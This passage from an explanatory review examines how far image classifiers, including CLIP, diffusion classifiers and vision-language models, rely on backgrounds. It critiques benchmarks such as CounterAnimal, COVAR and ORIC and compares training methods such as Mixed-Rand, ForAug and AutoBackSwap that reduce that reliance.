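Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of one model, the CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on each background. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy one, and the one with the lowest became the hard one. They dropped classes in which accuracy varied by five points or less. On the project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, they call the two groups "common" and "counter", but they didn't sort the photographs by how common the backgrounds are.

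This puts CLIP at a disadvantage, because other CLIP models learned from similar web pictures and probably share some of the associations that made those backgrounds hard. The model used to choose the backgrounds has the largest drop, 30.2 points, compared with 23.5 and 24.2 for models of the same design trained on OpenAI's data and on LAION-2B. Part of that drop depends on wording, since it shrank to 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues replaced the single sentence for each class with the average of 80 sentences.

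They say the bias is deliberate. Earlier test sets targeted the cues that ImageNet networks learn, which could make CLIP look more robust than it is, so they wanted a set that targets CLIP's cues. They also repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to make the choices, and called the result CounterAnimal-I. These are the drops on both sets, in percentage points, with OpenAI's versions of CLIP.

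| Design | Trained as | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 23.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classifier | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet classifier | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet classifier | 10.0 | 18.4 |

In all three pairs, the ImageNet network has the smaller drop on CounterAnimal and the larger drop on CounterAnimal-I. Averaged over the two sets, the drops in each pair differ by less than three points, and the ImageNet network's isn't always smaller. So CLIP and ImageNet networks seem to rely on somewhat different backgrounds, but these results give little evidence that either kind relies on backgrounds more.

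A more neutral test would choose backgrounds by how often they occur, without using any model. Wang and colleagues collected some of the necessary counts. For each class, they searched LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, and tallied the backgrounds in the 100 best matches. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 classes they list, so the names "common" and "counter" mostly fit the groups. But for arctic foxes, grass (26 pictures) was slightly more common than snow (23), although snow is the easy background. Some counts are also tiny, such as one flamingo on water and none against the sky.

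Test pictures chosen because they mislead ImageNet models can favour CLIP in a comparison. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well models separate pictures of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue for it, and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. But some of the cues came from the collection by Neuhaus and colleagues, who had looked for pictures that mislead ImageNet models.

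CLIP's robustness also seems to depend on how it chooses a label. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found that CLIP was clearly less robust to misleading cues when it used a final layer trained on ImageNet labels instead of comparing the image with sentences, although the image encoder was the same.

### Are the hard photographs hard because of their backgrounds?

CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups show different individual animals, which may differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, while one in water is probably standing, and a vulture in a tree may be partly hidden by branches.

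Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation network to outline the objects in each photograph, placed each object on grey, cropped the picture to it and enlarged the result. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. More than half of the gap remained, and they conclude that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons too.

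Even the missing 6.5 points may not all come from context, because cropping also enlarges small animals. The procedure also had the advantage of using the correct label. When a photograph contained several outlined objects, the researchers chose the one to which CLIP gave the highest probability of having that label. A second method, which didn't use the correct label, left a similar gap of 8.8 points.

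*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) looked instead at which part of the picture led to each error. Its method groups similar patches of a picture, hides one group at a time from CLIP, and measures how far the score for the predicted label falls. An error counts as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly outside the object. CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.23% and 7.26% of those errors were background-driven. That is about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so background-driven errors explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the two error rates.

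This probably understates the effect of the background, because the method counts only evidence in favour of the wrong label. Suppose CLIP recognises a jaguar partly by the water around it. If the jaguar is in a tree instead, CLIP may label it "cheetah" because of its spots. The error would count as foreground-driven even though the change of setting caused it. Removing backgrounds, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, takes away the background's evidence for both wrong and right labels, which may be why their estimate is larger.

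### Thirty-three classes on generated backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, that shows the same object in many settings. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes, including zebras, stoves and submarines, and used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place the object from each photograph in 20 settings, such as a snowy landscape, a living room and a railway track. CLIP ViT-B/16 was 23.78 percentage points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the original photographs.

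The drop in accuracy varied widely between classes. Accuracy hardly fell for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that feed in streams). Some of the wrong labels fit the new setting. For example, CLIP labelled a spider on a beach "crab".

The 23.78 points may not all come from the change of setting. Emu2 was told to leave the object alone, but it could still change the object's pixels. In a user study added to the conference version, *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated how well the edits preserved the object at 4.86 out of 5 on average, so badly altered objects are probably rare. There is also no control in which Emu2 regenerates the original kind of scene. In *ObjectCompose*, that step lowered accuracy by itself.

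The table gives results for some of the 18 CLIP variants, including SigLIP 2. The last column is each model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors driven by the background.

| Model and training data | Accuracy | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors, share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's data | 47.9% | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
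| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8% | 36.0% | 16.3% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels, DFN-5B | 65.2% | 15.9% | 5.5% |

The most accurate model scores 17.3 points higher than the least accurate, but it makes only slightly fewer background-driven errors (5.5% of pictures, compared with 7.3%). Most of the improvement therefore comes from avoiding other errors, such as confusing similar animals.

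Agarwal and colleagues conclude that smaller patches and carefully selected training data reduce reliance on the background. The two ViT-B models trained on DataComp-1B fit the claim about patch size, but OpenAI's two models show almost no difference. The evidence on training data is also weak. ViT-L/14 makes background-driven errors on 5.9% of pictures when trained on DataComp-1B and 6.8% when trained on LAION-2B.

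Object size had a much larger effect. In another part of the benchmark, a generative model extended the scene around each object, so the object took up less of the picture. The best model's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, and background-driven errors rose from 5.5% to 18.5% of pictures. *Corner Cases* found the same pattern in ImageNet networks, so training on captions doesn't seem to remove this weakness.

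### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, can also classify them. The procedure adds known noise to a photograph and asks the model to predict that noise once for each candidate description, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". The right description should help the model most, so the classifier outputs the label with the smallest error:

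$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[ w_t \sum_i \big(\epsilon_i - \hat{\epsilon}_i(z_t, t, y)\big)^2 \right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a compressed version of the photograph with noise of strength $t$, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added at position $i$, $\hat{\epsilon}_i$ is the model's prediction of that noise given label $y$, and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise strength. The error is averaged over many noise strengths and samples.

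Because the sum covers the whole picture, a large background can outweigh the object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture shows a cow on sand. The label "cow" gives an error 0.03 lower per position than "camel" on the cow, and "camel" gives an error 0.01 lower on the sand. If the cow fills 20% of the picture, the advantage for "cow" is 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 and the advantage for "camel" is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the classifier outputs "camel". If the cow fills 30%, the advantages are 0.009 and 0.007, and it outputs "cow".

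In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 2 with a CLIP model that uses the same text encoder. They tested both on pictures of 20 classes from *ObjectCompose*, to which they added a version with no background.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | CLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Generated from the class name | 96.95% | 99.62% |
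| Generated from a caption | 84.95% | 94.48% |
| Altered colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Altered texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| None | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The diffusion classifier lost 14.7 points of accuracy when colours were altered and 19.1 when textures were. CLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4 points according to the paper's table, although the text says about two. CLIP also started closer to 100%. In log-odds, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell by 1.40 with altered textures and CLIP's by 1.46, so these two results don't clearly show that the diffusion classifier is more sensitive.

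The two models differ more clearly when the background is removed. The diffusion classifier lost 10.1 points and CLIP lost only 0.4, a large difference on either scale. This suggests that the diffusion classifier relies more on the background, although a cut-out object may also be an especially unfamiliar input for a model that learned to reconstruct whole scenes.

Fathi and colleagues also mapped the error and found more of it in the background than on the object at every noise level. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because background error affects the choice between labels such as "cow" and "camel" only if it differs between them. A classifier built on the newer Stable Diffusion 3 also lost accuracy on altered textures, falling from 42.10% to 26.67%, but it was much less accurate to begin with.

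### Answering questions about a picture

A large vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model and answers in words. A classifier must pick one of a fixed set of labels, and the correct object is always in the picture. A question such as "Is there a sheep in the image?" involves no competing labels, and the right answer may be no. The background can then lead the model to miss an object that doesn't suit the scene, or to report one that would suit it but isn't there. A general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" also affects the score, whatever the background.

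Wang and colleagues tested two early vision-language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal by asking for the main object and comparing the probabilities of 20 possible answers. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 40.06% on easy photographs to 30.09% on hard ones. This drop of 10.0 points is smaller than the 14.3 points that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost with the same 20 labels, but LLaVA lost a quarter of its accuracy on easy photographs, while CLIP lost only a sixth. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked instead whether a named animal was present, performance fell sharply because the models often reported animals that weren't there.

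In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) studied yes-or-no questions about objects that don't fit their scenes. They first took 50 ordinary questions, half with the answer "yes", and changed the object named in each while keeping the photograph and the correct answer the same. For a photograph of a baseball field, for example, "baseball bat" became "vehicle". They measured performance with macro F1, which accounts for both missed objects and false reports. Four models scored 96 to 100 on the original questions and about 58 to 61 on the new ones, where guessing would give about 50.

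*ORIC* attributes the fall to the mismatch between object and scene, and rules out visual difficulty because the photographs are the same. But the questions are about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be much harder to see than the bat. The full benchmark has the same problem, because its 1,000 questions about present objects use only the smaller half of the objects in each photograph. From these, GPT-5 selected the ones that were unlikely given a list of the larger objects.

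The 1,000 questions about absent objects are better evidence, because a model can't get them wrong by overlooking a small object. CLIP selected these objects by how well their names matched a similar photograph. A model that reports a ball on an empty baseball field is probably relying on the setting, but one that reports a sheep in a field with a cow may only have mistaken the cow for a sheep.

On the full benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.55 and GPT-5 scored 78.61. Both answered "yes" less than half the time (45% and 42%), so they missed present objects more often than they reported absent ones. These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The benchmark also lacks matching questions about the same objects in ordinary scenes, so it can't show how many errors the scene caused.

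*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) used similar questions to study how to choose a model. It tested 21 models on photographs from COCO and two other collections, with questions about objects that were present and misleading questions about objects that were absent. The method measures how much each model relies on misleading cues and takes this into account when many misleading questions are expected. On COCO, it switched away from the model with the fewest ordinary errors once a quarter of the questions were misleading, but its choice was up to 7.2 points worse at some proportions of misleading questions.

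These figures compare ways of choosing a model, so they don't measure how much a background changes an answer. The correct answer to every misleading question is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such questions. Measuring the background's effect would require asking the same question about the same object in two settings, as the tests with composites do for fixed labels.

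## Can training reduce reliance on backgrounds, and what does it cost?

Xiao and colleagues closed the BG-Gap completely in 2020 by training a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand, a set of composite images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the object's class. The network was much less accurate on ordinary photographs, but most of that loss seems to come from training only on composites. Later methods that also train on ordinary photographs usually lose little or no accuracy.

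### Training on Mixed-Rand

The table compares this network with two others that had the same design and the same number of training images.

| Training images | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-Gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% | 23.0 | 41.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 | 14.6% |

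The Mixed-Rand network does equally well on fitting and random backgrounds. On Mixed-Next, where the background always matches a wrong class, it scores 71.1%, compared with 48.8% for the ordinary network. None of the other methods that Xiao and colleagues tried, including adversarial training, came close to eliminating the accuracy gap between fitting and random backgrounds.

The Mixed-Rand network lost 12.7 points of accuracy on the original photographs. This could be because it can't use context or because its training included no unedited photographs. The Mixed-Same network helps separate these two causes because it was also trained only on composites, but with backgrounds from the right class. It lost 10.9 points, so random backgrounds lowered accuracy by only another 1.8 points, about a seventh of the total.

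Context may account for somewhat more than 1.8 points. Mixed-Same backgrounds match only the broad class, so the network can't learn which setting suits which kind of fish. The 1.8-point figure is also uncertain, since its standard error could be as large as one point, even without counting variation between training runs.

Poor cut-outs don't seem to explain the rest of the loss. A network trained and tested on objects on black (Only-FG) scored 84.2%, nearly matching the 86.0% on photographs. But an object is harder to find among the other shapes and tiled patches of a composite than on black. The altered training sets are also no larger than the original one, so each object probably appeared on only one random background, and the network may have memorised some of the combinations.

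Training on mismatched backgrounds reduces reliance on them only if the backgrounds are random. A network trained on Mixed-Next scored 78.1% on that version but only 48.5% on Mixed-Same. On backgrounds alone it scored 8.2%, which is below chance. It had apparently learned to associate each background with the class it was paired with in training, for example the setting of a musical instrument with insects.

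Mixed-Rand is still used for training. In 2026, Lei You fine-tuned modern networks on it and on three other versions of ImageNet-9.

### How background augmentation works

Background augmentation creates composites like these throughout training, so the same object can appear on many backgrounds. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) applies it to all of ImageNet. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) presents AutoBackSwap, a method for smaller collections.

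ForAug and AutoBackSwap both start by finding the object in each picture. ForAug gives a segmentation network the class name and broader terms, such as "horse" for "sorrel", and gets up to three outlines per picture. It then uses six classifiers to help select the outline that leaves the object recognisable and the background uninformative. AutoBackSwap instead trains a small network to mark the object on a grid of 16 by 16 squares. For one dataset, labelling the 287 training examples for this network took one person just over four hours.

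Next, an inpainting network fills the hole the object leaves. The network might put the same kind of object back, so ForAug favors backgrounds that classifiers can't link to the original class. It also discards backgrounds that are at least 80% generated.

The program then pastes the object onto a background from another picture, usually at a new size and position, and keeps the original label. A dog pasted onto snow and later in training onto a beach is labelled "dog" both times, so learning the background does little to help the network predict the label.

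Nauen and colleagues' results suggest that composites work best alongside ordinary photographs. A small vision transformer reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training but 68.7% when trained only on composites, a loss similar to the one in the Mixed-Rand experiment. Mixing in original photographs, increasingly often as training went on, raised accuracy to 81.2%. Unfamiliarity with real pictures may not explain the whole loss, though, because the photographs also bring back some useful context.

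The full method raised accuracy from 77.6% to 81.1% for the medium-sized version of this transformer, but only from 78.3% to 78.8% for a ResNet-50. It made almost no difference to the small and medium versions of DeiT, whose training already used heavily altered images.

Both groups also tested the individual steps. In ForAug, accuracy was only 43.0% when the new backgrounds still contained their own objects, and rose to 68.7% when those objects were removed and the holes filled. In AutoBackSwap, filling the hole with the background's average colour worked almost as well as inpainting. Removing the old object therefore seems to matter much more than making the filling look natural.

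Outlines that were too wide did little harm in either method, while outlines that cut off parts of the object lowered accuracy sharply.

### Changing backgrounds before the labels come in

In 2021, Ryali and colleagues tested background augmentation on self-supervised networks, which first learn from pictures without labels. During this stage, the network receives two altered copies of the same picture and learns to give them similar descriptions. A simple classifier then learns the ImageNet labels from those descriptions. If both copies show a dog on the same lawn, the network can match them by the lawn and learn little about the dog.

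Ryali and colleagues replaced the background in a minority of the copies, either with plain grey or with a background from another picture. For MoCo-v2, in which the network has to pick the matching copy from among many other pictures, they also put the two matching copies on different backgrounds and included a different picture with the same background as one of the copies. A network that matches pictures by background would then choose the wrong one.

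The table shows results for three self-supervised methods before and after adding random backgrounds, with the trap included for MoCo-v2. The last two columns are drops in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Original to Mixed-Same | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 67.7% → 69.5% | 14.4% → 18.2% | 10.9 → 6.3 | 11.1 → 3.8 |
| BYOL | 72.7% → 73.9% | 20.4% → 22.3% | 8.7 → 5.9 | 6.6 → 4.6 |
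| SwAV | 72.2% → 73.4% | 16.1% → 18.1% | 11.9 → 8.6 | 10.9 → 9.3 |

All three networks became more accurate on ordinary photographs while relying less on backgrounds. With longer training, the BG-Gaps fell to 4.4 points for both MoCo-v2 and BYOL, and to 9.0 for SwAV.

The same changes barely changed the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with labels from the start. The best settings gave 76.6%, compared with 76.4% without augmentation, and stronger augmentation lowered accuracy slightly. Ryali and colleagues suggest that changing backgrounds helps most when a model is trained by comparing pictures, because pictures with the same background are otherwise easy to match. ForAug's gains for vision transformers show that supervised training can benefit too, but ForAug also varies the object's size and position, so its gains may not come only from the backgrounds.

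### AutoBackSwap and missing combinations

Many methods for reducing reliance on backgrounds need some training pictures that break the usual link between object and background, such as cows on sand. AutoBackSwap can create these combinations when the training set has none.

Roder and Schweighofer tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Classifiers must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training pictures show the bird on its matching background. Roder and Schweighofer also trained on only those pictures. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

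| Method | Worst group, all training pictures | Worst group, matching backgrounds only | All test pictures, matching backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| Counterfactual and factual images | 85.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Group DRO gives the most training weight to the combination with the worst results, and DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced set of combinations. Neither can help with combinations that never occur in training. The fourth method, from *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, also edits the pictures. It used exact outlines for the whole training set, but AutoBackSwap did better with 287 roughly labelled examples.

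The comparison is weaker evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by ignoring backgrounds. Many of the test pictures have mismatched backgrounds, and Roder and Schweighofer chose not to weight the groups by their share of the training data. AutoBackSwap could therefore have lost some accuracy on birds in their usual settings and still improved the average. The link between class and background is also much stronger here than for most ImageNet classes, which leaves more room for improvement.

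Similar methods work on existing CLIP models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes retraining CLIP on images made by pasting each object in a small set onto many random backgrounds. With 50 or 100 objects, adding more backgrounds improved worst-group accuracy, though each addition helped less than the last.

### Learning about objects or learning about pasting?

A network trained on composites might do better on ImageNet-9 simply because it has adapted to pasted images. The risk is especially high in the experiments by Ryali and colleagues, who filled the holes in their random backgrounds with tiled strips, as was done in ImageNet-9.

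This familiarity may have helped. In their results for BYOL and SwAV, the drop from Original to Mixed-Same shrank by more points than the BG-Gap did. The background in Mixed-Same still fits the broad class, so much of this improvement may come from tolerating compositing artifacts, though some could come from relying less on the object's exact original scene.

However, training on composites can't by itself explain the Mixed-Rand result. The Mixed-Same network was trained just as much on composites, but it scored 51.4% on Mixed-Rand, lower than the network trained on photographs. Only the network trained on random backgrounds scored higher than the photograph-trained network, by 18 points.

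Two of AutoBackSwap's test sets contain pictures that an image generator made as a whole, so the objects have no pasted edges. On one, with four types of vehicle in four settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. On the other, with four dog breeds, accuracy rose by 13 points in the hardest version where each breed had two usual settings, but didn't improve in the easiest version with one main setting per breed. Training on composites can therefore help with pictures that contain no pasting, although none of these test images is a photograph.

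The most direct evidence on unedited photographs comes from ForAug. Nauen and colleagues report that training with it raised accuracy on CounterAnimal for both common and uncommon backgrounds, but more for uncommon ones, which narrowed the gap. Some of that narrowing may come from better recognition of small or off-centre animals, which ForAug also trains.

A separate experiment on a small version of ImageNet compared pasting objects back onto their own filled-in backgrounds with pasting them onto backgrounds from any class. Accuracy was highest with backgrounds from any class. Both conditions involve pasting and moving the object, so the extra gain must come from the more varied backgrounds.

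The gains of 1.9 to 3.8 points that Ryali and colleagues report on ObjectNet were also measured on real photographs. But a network can improve on ObjectNet by handling pose or size better, so these gains are weaker evidence that it relies less on backgrounds.

### When another cue takes over

A network that can no longer use one cue may rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the UrbanCars dataset. Each picture has a car pasted onto an urban or rural scene, with an extra object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, the scene matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does the extra object.

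Four methods used labels for the scene but not for the extra object: Group DRO, DFR, SUBG (which reduces all groups to the same size) and DI (which trains separate outputs for the two kinds of scene). The table shows accuracy on the usual mix of pictures, and how many points it falls when only the scene or only the extra object is unusual.

| Method | Usual mix | Drop with unusual scene | Drop with unusual extra object |
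|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 |
| Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 |
| DI | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 |
| SUBG | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 |
| DFR | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 |

All four methods reduced reliance on the scene and increased reliance on the extra object. DI and SUBG eliminated the drop tied to the scene, but the drop tied to the extra object more than doubled with DI and more than tripled with SUBG. The extra object is also part of the background, so these methods shifted some of the network's reliance from one part of the background to another. A method that replaces everything around the car would remove both cues.

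Replacing the background can't remove cues on the object. Many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, and networks learn to associate the watermark with the label "carton". Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to all the validation images, which lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then retrained only the network's last layer, using different kinds of altered pictures.

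| Measure | Ordinary pictures | Background augmentation | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.39% | 76.03% | 76.25% |
| BG-Gap | 5.19 | 4.67 | 3.82 |
| Drop when texture is changed | 69.43 | 68.41 | 61.00 |
| Drop when a watermark is added, all classes | 25.40 | 25.01 | 6.18 |
| Gain on cartons when a watermark is added | 30 | 36 | 10 |

Li, Evtimov and colleagues count background augmentation among the methods that reduce one shortcut but strengthen another, because the gain on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the increase is only three images. Across all classes, the watermark and changes of texture both did slightly less harm than before. The evidence that background augmentation strengthened other shortcuts is therefore much weaker here than in UrbanCars. The BG-Gap also improved by only about half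 a point. Retraining only the last layer may have limited both effects, since it leaves the network's visual features unchanged.

Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, improved on every measure of reliance in the table. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration, and another layer that estimates which alteration a picture has and weights their outputs accordingly. Without that extra layer, the BG-Gap was 4.81 instead of 3.82. Much of the improvement thus depends on recognising altered pictures and may not carry over to an unedited photograph of a cow on a beach.

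General-purpose alterations to training pictures can increase reliance on backgrounds. On UrbanCars, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training picture into another, increased the accuracy drop with an unusual background from 15.3 to 45.0 points. Roder and Schweighofer found that combining CutMix with two other alterations also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, especially when the training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds (from 33.4% to 15.9%).

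### When the object isn't enough

A classifier should use the background when the object alone is ambiguous. Suppose a small white ball in a photograph is too blurred to tell whether it has dimples. It could be a golf ball or a ping-pong ball, which are separate ImageNet classes. If 95% of such balls on grass are golf balls, a classifier that uses the grass will be right 95% of the time, while one that ignores it can only guess and will be right half the time.

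Using the background needn't cause errors when the object is clear. Suppose a golf ball is on a table. Its visible dimples favour "golf ball" by 99 to 1, while the table favours "ping-pong ball" by 19 to 1. If the two classes are equally common and the clues are independent, the combined odds are 99/19, or about 5 to 1 in favour of "golf ball", so a classifier that weighs both clues correctly would still get the right answer. Training only on random backgrounds teaches a network to ignore the background, even when the ball is blurred and the background could help identify it.

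Ryali and colleagues tested networks trained with changed backgrounds on a task in which the background matters most, naming the type of place in a photograph. On Places-205, a collection with 205 types of scene, these networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. Accuracy fell from 28.7% to 25.8% for MoCo-v2, from 44.5% to 42.1% for BYOL and from 49.6% to 48.1% for SwAV.

For such cases they suggest a network with shared early layers and two outputs, only one of which learns to ignore backgrounds. Users who know they need to name places could then choose the other output. For a mixed collection of clear and blurred objects, the network would also need a way to weight the two outputs for each picture.
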